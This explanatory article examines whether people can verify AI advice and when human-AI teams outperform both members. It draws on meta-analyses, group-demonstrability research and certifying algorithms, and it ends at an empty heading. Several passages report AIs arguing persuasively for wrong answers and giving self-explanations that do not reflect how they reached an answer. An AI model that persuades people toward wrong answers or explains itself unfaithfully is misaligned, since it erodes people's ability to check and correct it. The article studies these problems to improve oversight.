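# Verifiability of AI advice as a condition for human-AI teams to outperform both members

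## Human-AI teams and the problem of telling good advice from bad

The verifiability of AI advice is the extent to which a person can tell whether a particular answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct. The idea comes from research on human-AI teams, in which a person makes decisions using a machine's recommendations. People often set up such teams hoping that the two together will decide better than either would alone.

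Fake hotel reviews are a common test case. A person reads a review and must decide whether a real guest wrote it. An AI system labels the review deceptive and may highlight a few words that influenced its answer. The person cannot check a booking record or question the guest, so they must accept or reject the label on impression alone, which is unreliable. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 comparison of ways to combine human and machine judgments, reports that unaided people in one such experiment were 51.1% accurate, only slightly better than chance.

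*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes AI-advised decision making, in which an AI makes a recommendation on a single case, possibly with an explanation, and a person considers all of this before making the final choice. The person can err through over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

### When a team counts as better

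A human-AI team shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member but not its best one. It shows complementary performance, also called strong synergy, when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose a person and an AI separately judge the same 100 reviews, choosing between two possible labels for each. The person gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 50 reviews, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. They therefore disagree on 40 reviews. If the person keeps every answer the two agree on, the team's score depends on how the person settles those 40.

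| What the person does when the AI disagrees | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected | Team score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own answer every time | 10 | 30 | 60 | No gain |
| Tosses a coin | 15 | 15 | 70 on average | Equal to the average member |
| Follows the AI on 20 of the 30 reviews where it is right and 5 of the 10 where it is wrong | 15 | 10 | 75 | Weak synergy |
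| Follows the AI every time | 20 | 0 | 80 | Weak synergy |
| Follows the AI on 27 of the 30 reviews where it is right and 4 of the 10 where it is wrong | 14 | 3 | 83 | Complementary performance |

The count of wrong answers accepted includes the 10 reviews that the person and the AI both get wrong, because the person sees no disagreement to prompt a second look. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 90 reviews right.

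A person who always follows the AI gains 20 points and contributes nothing. If the person sides with the AI in a share *q* of the disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, the expected score is 50 + 30*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 60 + 20*q*. This score rises as the person trusts the AI more, up to 80, the AI's score on its own. Anything that increases trust will therefore raise the person's accuracy, even if it gives them no information about the review. To score above 80, the person must follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, by enough to make up for the correct AI answers they reject.

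Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which people who saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation were more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation and people who worked alone. In all of these studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, and the team never outperformed the AI. Fok and Weld conclude that one cannot tell whether the explanations improved people's judgment or merely persuaded them to defer to the AI. If the AI were less accurate than the people, the same deference would lower the team's accuracy.

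Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementary performance formally. Let *L* be the error that each party makes on a set of cases with known answers. The team achieves complementary performance if *L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(AI)}. They point out that one can compute this only after the right answers are known, so it can't guide a person who is making the choice. The standard is also relative. A team with 57% accuracy meets it if its members have 52% and 55%, even if 57% is too low to be useful for the purpose. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort it took, so a team that gets one more case in a thousand right after hours of deliberation meets it too.

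Complementary performance, in which the team outperforms both of its members, is the natural standard when the better member could be used alone. But if law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a team may be worth having even if it outperforms only the unaided person and not the AI.

### The experimental record from 2020 to 2023

The largest survey of such experiments compiled by hand is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, then checked the papers that cited, or were cited by, those that qualified. To qualify, a paper had to present an original experiment and give performance figures for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments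 and yielded 370 effect sizes.

Each effect is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of human and AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the human alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The typical team in these experiments therefore fell short of complementary performance. The positive figure may be somewhat too high, since there were signs that studies showing a gain over the unaided human were more likely to be published. There were no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

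The effects vary very widely around the average. The supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) plots 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, and in 140 of them (44%) the team outperformed both members. Many of those margins may be noise, but complementary performance was not rare.

Some of the variation is associated with the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options or gave a number, the average effect relative to the better member alone was −0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content such as text or images, it was +0.19. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, too few to distinguish +0.19 from zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so each member can do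 the part it does better. In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then made the final choice.

The relative strength of the two members mattered more. The team beat both members by an average of 0.46 when the human alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54 when the AI was stronger. About two thirds of the effects (249 of 370) came from experiments with a stronger AI, so the negative overall average partly reflects what researchers chose to test.

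Cabrera and colleagues ran a set of experiments, described in the meta-analysis, that illustrates the contrast. They changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this is probably true. The explanation is plausible, but the data do not isolate it. The bird and review tasks may also differ in how well a person can test the AI's label against the case itself, and a comparison across tasks cannot separate general skill from the ability to check a given answer.

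### Newer evidence on generative AI

All of these figures describe systems tested before mid-2023, mostly classifiers and other predictive models. The average effect relative to the better member rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to +0.11 in those published in 2023, though the 2023 average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A reader in 2024 could have hoped from this trend that the deficit was disappearing.

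Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricting it to generative AI and pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Combinations again outperformed humans alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those the combinations again did worse than the better member (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the deficit to 0.20. The two collections of studies barely overlap, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

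The update's estimates warrant some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on full papers. Errors of that size could shift the estimates, but they would have to be heavily biased in one direction to turn a deficit of 0.35 into a gain.

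### What explanations added

Much of the research in this field has tried to help people by explaining the AI's advice to them. Explanations made no detectable difference in the experiments from 2020 to 2023. Compared with the better member working alone, the average effect of teaming was −0.25 when participants saw an explanation and −0.21 when they did not, according to the preprint's supplement. Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

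In *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over the unaided human, but they report no similar association for performance relative to the better member. We would expect this if explanations mostly made people more willing to accept a stronger AI's answers, although the analysis cannot establish the cause.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 original papers to check whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the studies included such feedback. The average effect was −0.31 when people had explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they had both (24 effects, credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may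 explain the result. Feedback over a series of cases can teach people how often the AI errs and on what sort of case, but it doesn't let them check whether the answer in front of them is correct.

Persuasive explanations do not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction scored higher than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read explanations the experimenters had written to be mildly or strongly persuasive. The comparison was exploratory, and some people will beat an AI by luck over a limited number of cases.

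The 2024 meta-analysis coded explanations as present or absent, which grouped very different kinds together. Feature importance shows how much each input, such as a defendant's age or number of past arrests, counted towards the AI's answer. Text highlights do the same for words, as in the hotel review. Similar examples are cases that resemble the one at hand, and a counterfactual describes a change to the case that would have altered the answer. Some systems write out a rationale. Others supply a source, such as an encyclopedia passage where the person can look for the answer.

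The kind of explanation an AI gives can affect whether people follow its bad advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which the AI was sometimes confident and wrong. People followed its wrong advice more often when the explanation used similar examples than when it used features or rules.

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps a human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. They argue that most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer without giving the person a way to check it, and that in most tasks no explanation would make the answer easy to check.

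## What makes a correct answer demonstrable in human groups

Fok and Weld's proposal has a precedent in social psychology. When only one member of a group solves a problem, the others must decide whether to adopt that person's answer, much as a person must decide whether to adopt an AI's recommendation. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, studied such groups from the 1960s on. In his account, the group's decision depends on whether the member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. He and his colleagues called this property of a task demonstrability, and Fok and Weld equate it with verification.

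### Intellective and judgmental tasks

In 1980 Laughlin and John Adamopoulos arranged group tasks along a continuum. At one end are intellective tasks, such as a Sudoku or an algebra problem, which have a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical system. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as choosing a poster for a concert, which call for evaluation or taste and have no such answer. A group succeeds at an intellective task by finding the correct answer and at a judgmental task by reaching agreement.

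A task can have a right answer and still lie far from the intellective end if nobody can prove that answer when the decision is made. Fok and Weld give predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and assessing a loan application as examples of judgmental tasks. Whether the defendant reoffends or the borrower repays becomes known only later. Similarly, a hotel review is either genuine or fake, but its reader cannot prove which.

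### The four conditions

Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable:

1. The members share a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary and grammar, or a set of axioms and permitted operations.
2. They have enough information to reach a solution within that system.
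3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

A well-known puzzle meets all four conditions. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. Everyone in the group knows arithmetic, and the two facts about the prices are enough to find the answer. Someone who said 10 cents can see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, whereas a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat fit both facts. The member who found the answer can explain this in a few seconds.

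The conditions can also fail on problems that have a correct answer. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) discusses an earlier experiment in which group discussion led 13-year-olds to give more wrong answers than before. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children had presumably never learned, so they could not recognise a correct solution. On multiple-choice questions, a member may also pick the right option by luck and be unable to demonstrate that it is correct.

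### How many correct members a group needs

Laughlin and Ellis found that groups working on mathematical problems adopted the correct answer if just one member had it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". In general, the less demonstrable an answer is, the more members must already hold it before the group will adopt it. Under "truth-supported wins", the group needs two correct members.

The task affects which pattern a group follows, since the same groups can follow different patterns on different tasks. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) gave 501 high school students two tests, first alone and then, for most of them, in groups of four. In the Remote Associates Test, people look for one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Anyone who hears the word can check it against all three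 clues, and truth wins best described the groups on this test. On the Otis, a test of general mental ability, truth-supported wins described groups in which three or four members knew the answer, while a single correct member faced strong pressure to conform.

Questions about facts of the world are even harder to settle by argument. Someone who knows the capital of Kazakhstan can name it but can't derive it from anything the others already accept, so the others have to go by how sure the speaker sounds or how many people agree. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Asher Koriat showing that weighting each member's answer by their confidence can reproduce a group's answers to general-knowledge questions. Even a group in which most members know the answer can get it wrong. In a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, which *Group deliberation* summarises, such groups were right 79% of the time.

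The difference between needing one correct member and needing two can be large. Suppose each of *r* members has the same chance *p* of solving a problem alone, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*r*. If truth wins, the group fails only in that case, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*.

If each of four members has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.78⁴, or about 63%. If the group needs two correct members, we subtract the chance that exactly one is right, which is 4 × 0.22 × 0.78³, or about 42%. The group's chance is then about 21%, so the four people would gain nothing over the 22% chance each has alone.

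The 22% comes from an experiment by Trouche and colleagues with Swiss students, who worked on a logic problem alone and then in groups of three to five. After discussion, 14 of 22 groups (64%) had the right answer, very close to the prediction. The match is partly luck, because only 11 groups contained someone who had solved the problem alone. All 11 adopted that person's answer, and the other three successful groups worked it out together.

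The formula applies to one problem at a time. On a test where everyone can solve the same half of the problems and nobody can solve the rest, the average *p* is 0.5, but groups of four will score 50%, not the 94% that the formula gives for that average. Members of a group can correct one another only if they fail on different problems.

Groups sometimes do better than the best of the same number of people working separately. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, asked people to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, saw the result in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was correct. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than pairs did, and fewer than the best of an equal number of individuals. Adding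 a fourth or fifth member made no difference. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found that groups of three outperformed pairs and individuals, including the best individuals, on arithmetic puzzles in which letters replace digits.

### Recognising truth and rejecting error

A group may be able to prove one answer wrong without being able to prove another right. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working independently on problems that required inferring a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched only the second-best individual at proposing correct hypotheses, but matched the best at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence ruled out.

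The logic of the task suggests a reason. Suppose a hidden rule accepts some playing cards and rejects others, and it has accepted the four of hearts and the eight of diamonds. "Red cards" and "even cards" both fit. If the rule then accepts the six of clubs, anyone can see that "red cards" is wrong, but "even cards" is still unproven because "cards below nine" also fits. The member with the correct hypothesis therefore has less to show the others, because no small set of examples can establish a rule, even though a single example can refute one.

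In a second experiment, the researchers supplied more evidence, in five sets of examples instead of fewer, and allowed more time. 

The groups then matched the best individuals both at finding correct hypotheses and at avoiding refuted ones.

### Argument or confidence

Groups may adopt the right answer because the people who have it tend to be more confident, and the others follow that confidence rather than the argument. Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of the argument from that of confidence by removing the speaker. Participants solved a problem alone and then read one short argument for a different answer, which the researchers had adapted from what other participants had said or written. The text gave no sign of how confident its author was.

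| Experiment | Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | Right at first, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two similar puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Logic problem | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Logic problem, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

In the larger test of the logic problem, 62 of the 65 people who switched could then justify the correct answer, so they had not merely deferred. People who had been very sure of their wrong answer were as likely to switch as people who had been unsure. When the researchers altered the question so that the winning argument sounded the same but was no longer valid, only one of 26 people accepted it.

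Confidence still matters when people talk face to face. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In Trouche and colleagues' own experiment with ten-year-olds, 14 of 15 groups settled on the correct answer on two arithmetic problems, but only 8 of 13 did on a third, where confident children with a tempting wrong answer often prevailed. The children who solved that problem had understood it, so they had a valid demonstration to offer.

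Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers have observed group discussions directly, so it is unclear how often correct members actually demonstrate their solutions. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson also found that a lone correct member who lacks confidence may not speak up.

### One person and one AI

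Laughlin's conditions apply to AI-advised decisions with some adjustment. First, the person and the AI need a common system for stating an answer and the grounds for it, such as arithmetic or the rules of a maze. Explanations based on highlighted words usually lack one. A person can see that "luxury" counted towards labelling a review "deceptive", but no agreed rule leads from that word to the conclusion that the review is fake.

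The person also needs enough information to determine the answer. Fok and Weld observe that whether someone reoffends depends partly on circumstances that neither the person making the prediction nor the AI can see, and no explanation can make up for that. Sometimes the AI can supply the missing information, as when it shows an encyclopedia passage that answers a factual question.

The person must recognise a correct solution without help from other listeners. This takes less skill than solving the problem. Someone who cannot solve a maze can still see whether the AI's path crosses a wall, as long as they know what a valid path is. Judging an AI's reading of a prostate scan demands more, because the person must know where the prostate lies and what a dark area may mean.

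Finally, the AI must be able to demonstrate that its answer is correct. A classifier that outputs only a label cannot do this even when the label is right, just as a group member who guessed correctly cannot. Motivation has no literal counterpart here, because the support an AI offers for its answer depends on how its developers built and trained it. Time is mostly a constraint on the person, who still has to read a long argument that the AI may produce in seconds.

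### Where the analogy fails

In Laughlin's groups, several people had to settle on a common answer, and a correct member could hold out or find an ally. When an AI advises a person, the person alone decides. If the person is right and the AI is wrong, the person can keep their answer without convincing anyone. But if only the AI is right, no second member can back it up. Under truth-supported wins, the pair would therefore get only the answers that both already had right, which is 50 in the earlier example of 100 hotel reviews. Under truth wins, they would get 90. The evidence that groups can beat their best individuals also comes mainly from groups of three or more, rather than pairs.

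Some of the social obstacles are weaker in a human-AI pair. The person faces no majority, and if the AI always gives a recommendation, the person will see any correct answer it produces, whereas a shy group member might stay silent.

A more serious difference is that an AI can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so fluency is little help in judging which answer is right. In a human group, the member who is wrong usually has the weaker argument. The participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments resisted every argument for a wrong answer in the table above, but those arguments came from people who had made a common mistake. Anyone who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered the tempting answer and rejected it, whereas an AI can argue for a wrong answer that the person has never thought about.

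The exchange between a person and an AI is also often one-way. Members of a group can ask questions, rephrase an argument and answer objections, but Fok and Weld noted in 2023 that most AI systems gave a single fixed explanation and rarely took input from the person. The experiments with printed arguments were similarly one-way, and fewer than half of the people who were wrong changed their minds. When groups discussed the same logic problem face to face, all 11 groups with a correct member reached the right answer. Some members may have gone along without understanding it, since only 31 of the 55 people in successful groups could solve two new problems of the same kind on their own.

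A one-way argument can thus leave a team less accurate than its better member, even when it never misleads anyone. Suppose the person judging the 100 hotel reviews switched to the AI's answer in 45% of the 30 cases where only the AI was right, as people did with the bat-and-ball puzzles, and never switched where only the person was right. The team would get 73 or 74 reviews right, more than the person's 60 but fewer than the AI's 80.

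## What it means to verify an AI recommendation

Verifying an AI's recommendation means establishing whether that particular answer is correct, which is how Fok and Weld use the word. A person may know how often an AI system errs and which inputs influence it most, and still not know whether the answer in front of them is right.

### Solving again, trusting a record and understanding the model

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit but doesn't draw it. The person can confirm this only by solving the maze. Solving the problem independently counts as verification, but it makes the AI redundant, because someone who solves every case does no better than they would alone. On tasks where people often make mistakes, it also doesn't establish whether the AI is right. Someone who judges a hotel review genuine and then learns that the AI labelled it fake knows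 that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which.

A good track record is a reason to accept an answer without checking it. Ferrario and colleagues base their account of human-AI teams on computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in accepting a computational process's output if the process usually gives adequate results for the task. They acknowledge that a reliable process will sometimes be wrong. If an AI labels 80 of 100 hotel reviews correctly, its record supports all 100 labels equally, including the 20 that are wrong.

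Knowing how a model works doesn't show that its answer is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make this distinction with three functions. For a case *X*, *f*(*X*) is the true answer, *g*(*X*) is the model's answer, and *z*(*X*) is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. A person who can predict *g*(*X*) for new cases understands the model, but to verify its answer they need to know *z*(*X*).

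Most explanation methods, including feature importance, draw only on *g*. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once a person has seen the model's answer, such an explanation cannot improve their judgment of *f*(*X*) or *z*(*X*) unless they have some knowledge of the task. They imagine an alien who understands no human language and must sort texts by topic with an AI's help. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the association is correct. The alien's best policy is to accept every answer, so the team cannot outperform the AI. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can extract from the case.

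### Hard to find, quick to check

Fok and Weld compare helpful explanations with the certificates of NP-complete problems, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science. A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm a "yes" quickly. As the problem grows, the time needed to check a certificate increases only moderately, while the time needed to find one increases exponentially in the worst cases with every known method.

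One such problem is 3-colouring. Given a set of points with lines between some of them, can we colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour? With 20 points there are 3²⁰ possible colourings, or about 3.5 billion. A clever search can skip most of them, but the work still grows steeply as points are added. With 40 lines, we can check a proposed colouring in 40 comparisons, without knowing how it was found.

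A person can check a path through a maze in much the same way, by following it from the entrance to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The effort is proportional to the length of the path, not to the number of wrong turns available. The comparison with NP-complete problems is loose, since solving an ordinary maze is not NP-complete and a computer can do it quickly. But for a person, finding a path takes much more work than checking one. Fok and Weld argue that the AI can do the slow search while the person accepts the paths that work and solves only the mazes where the AI's path fails. The team could then outperform both members even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

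Some software uses the same principle. A certifying algorithm returns each output together with a witness, which is evidence that this output is correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the program would return 6 along with the numbers −1 and 3, because

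6 = (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30).

The user checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the sum is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The user has confirmed the answer without knowing anything about the program's record or method.

*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) takes two requirements for certificates from earlier work. The first is checkability, which means it is easy to check whether a certificate is correct. The second is simplicity, which means it is easy to prove that a correct certificate establishes the answer. Someone who can do the multiplication above but doesn't see why it rules out a larger divisor can check the certificate but still has no reason to accept the answer.

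The checker can also make mistakes. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes checking programs so simple that their correctness is evident, and notes that an error can go unnoticed only if the main program gives a wrong output and the checker misses the flaw in the program's certificate. In AI-advised decisions the checker is a person, who may overlook a flaw such as a wall blocking the recommended path.

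### What a path through a maze can prove

Even in a maze, a careful check may settle less than the question asks.

| What the AI claims | What it shows | What the person can establish |
|---|---|---|
| There is a route | A path that reaches the exit | There is a route |
| There is a route | A path that crosses a wall | This path fails, but another may exist |
| There is no route | Several dead ends | These paths fail, but another may exist |
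| Exit A is the nearest of three | A valid path to A | How far A is at most, but B or C may be nearer |
| Exit A is the nearest of three | Valid paths to all three exits | Which of the drawn paths is shortest, but a shorter one to B or C may exist |

A valid path through the maze proves that the answer "yes" is right, but an invalid path doesn't prove it wrong, so a person who finds a mistake in the path must go back to solving the maze. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. The card rule in the previous section was one-sided in the other direction, since examples could refute a hypothesis but not prove it.

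An AI can sometimes give evidence that a problem has no solution in a form that a person can check. To show that a maze has no route, it could shade an area that contains the entrance but not the exit. The person would follow the area's edge to confirm that the wall around it is unbroken, which may be no harder than following a path. In 3-colouring, four points that are all joined to one another rule out any solution, since two of them would have to share a colour. But some sets of points have no valid colouring even though they contain no such foursome, and nobody has found a kind of short proof that works for all of them. Whether a person can verify only one of the two possible answers therefore depends partly on the task and partly on what the AI shows.

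The version with three exits is a thought experiment by Fok and Weld. They predict that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not produce complementary performance, because it does little to reduce the work of checking, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. They did not test either prediction, and the second depends on the paths being the shortest. Suppose the AI recommends exit A and draws paths of 30 steps to A, 36 to B and 41 to C. The path to B proves only that B is at most 36 steps away. If the AI has missed a 28-step path to B, its recommendation is wrong, and comparing the three drawn paths will not reveal the error.

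The AI could fully prove the shortest distance by numbering every square so that the entrance is 0 and the numbers on neighbouring open squares never differ by more than one. Each step then raises the number by at most one, so a square marked 36 must be at least 36 steps from the entrance. But to check the numbering, the person has to inspect the whole maze, which is about as much work as searching it.

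Fok and Weld therefore treat verifiability as a spectrum. One end has tasks where the outcome has no connection to the features of the case, or where the AI's errors are random, and the other has problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. An incomplete explanation can also help. If the AI draws 90% of the path to the exit of a maze, the person must still find the rest, but Fok and Weld think this may save enough effort to improve the team's performance. The explanation's layout on the screen and the person's willingness to study it can also make a difference.

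### Birthplaces, film reviews and loans

Two explanations can look alike but differ in what they let a person check. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to criticise the characters and concludes that the film was terrible.

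A single sentence can establish a person's birthplace, but a review's verdict depends on the balance of the whole text, so no excerpt can show that the rest doesn't outweigh it. The reader could check the verdict by reading the full review, but that would mean repeating the AI's task.

The encyclopedia passage also differs from a maze path, because it brings in new information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider explanations computed from nothing more than the details of the case and the AI's prediction. Let *R* be the best score that an ideal reasoner can expect, given the case details *X*, the prediction *Ŷ* and the explanation *Z*. They prove that

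*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could work out everything in it from what they already had. The same is true of a path through a maze, since the maze already contains all the facts about its routes. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the same work, Jessica Hullman adds that such explanations can still help real people extract information they would otherwise miss. A path is useful because people find mazes hard. A passage from an outside source could help even an ideal reasoner, because the question about Einstein doesn't contain the answer.

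Some predictions can't be verified with the information available at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither borrower is likely to default, but one repays the loan and the other doesn't. No check could have approved one prediction and rejected the other. If 10% of applicants with these details default, predicting repayment is the best anyone can do, and it will be wrong for one applicant in ten. A loan officer can still verify parts of the application, such as whether the stated income matches the applicant's payslips, but not the prediction itself. The same is true of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

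In other cases the fact already exists, but the person deciding may never learn it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The biopsy would show whether the patient has the disease, but a physician who decides against it never finds out. An AI's advice to skip the biopsy is therefore hard to verify even in hindsight. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

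### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that it matters little for a single decision, though many researchers regard it as a basic requirement. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of people who reach an answer by quick intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. A listener can check the justification even though it doesn't describe how they found the answer. A list of all the numerical weights in a large linear model describes exactly how the model works, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

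Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the "explanations" language models give of their own output do not accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced it. On Fok and Weld's view, a reader can still verify the output if the text contains a derivation and the reader can confirm every step.

The case for faithfulness is stronger when a person works with the same AI over many decisions. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can and cannot do. In one of their examples, an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. The radiologist can conclude that the AI responds to such artefacts and be wary of its diagnosis on later scans that contain one, but this conclusion is true only if the highlight is faithful. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest combining explanations with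 error rates, for instance by telling people that a detector of fake hotel reviews is 90% accurate when the word "Chicago" is an important feature.

Faithfulness can also matter within a single decision. A radiologist who rejects a diagnosis because the explanation highlights an artefact is assuming that the AI relied on that artefact. Fok and Weld's argument therefore works for explanations that a person checks against the case, such as a path or a derivation, but not for explanations that a person uses to look for faults in the AI's reasoning.

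### Judging an answer by its reasons

Fok and Weld doubt that looking for faulty reasoning helps much. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, so explanations that clearly expose an error are rare. The AI can also be right for the wrong reason. If the patient whose scan contains the artefact does have cancer, a radiologist who rejects the diagnosis because of the bad reason will reject a correct answer. A more careful radiologist will see that the diagnosis could still be right, but must then read the scan from scratch, so the AI has saved no time.

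Both problems arose in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), which asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's advice. Half of the participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was feature importance for eight of the cases and, for the other eight, two similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

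With feature importance explanations, participants who had been right alone saw a wrong AI prediction 31 times, and they ended up with the wrong answer in 18 of those cases. In eight of the 18, the participant said they had little sense of the right answer. In six, they agreed with the explanation, and in four, they disagreed with it but still followed the AI. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction alone may have caused some of these errors.

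Explanations also sometimes led participants to reject correct answers. When the AI explained its answers with feature importance, there were 95 occasions on which both it and the participant were initially right. On six of these, the participant switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they disagreed with something in the explanation. This never happened on the 88 comparable occasions when the AI showed similar cases instead.

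### Checking an answer against a source

Fok and Weld limit the Einstein example to trusted sources. A person who reads the passage can confirm that the encyclopedia gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. To conclude that he was born there, they must also rely on the encyclopedia's record of accuracy, much as computational reliabilism would have them rely on the AI's. Reading a source is therefore partly verification and partly a transfer of trust from the AI to the source. Checking a maze path requires no such transfer, because the person can see the walls.

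Transferring trust from an AI to a source is worthwhile if the source is more reliable. Suppose an AI answers 80% of factual questions correctly, an encyclopedia is right about 99% of them, and a reader accepts an answer only when the encyclopedia supports it. If the AI and the encyclopedia err independently, at most about one accepted answer in 400 will be wrong. If the AI has learned all of the encyclopedia's mistakes, about one in 80 will be wrong. Both rates are far below the AI's own error rate of one in five, but they assume that the encyclopedia passage is genuine and that the reader has understood it correctly.

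### What the checker must already know

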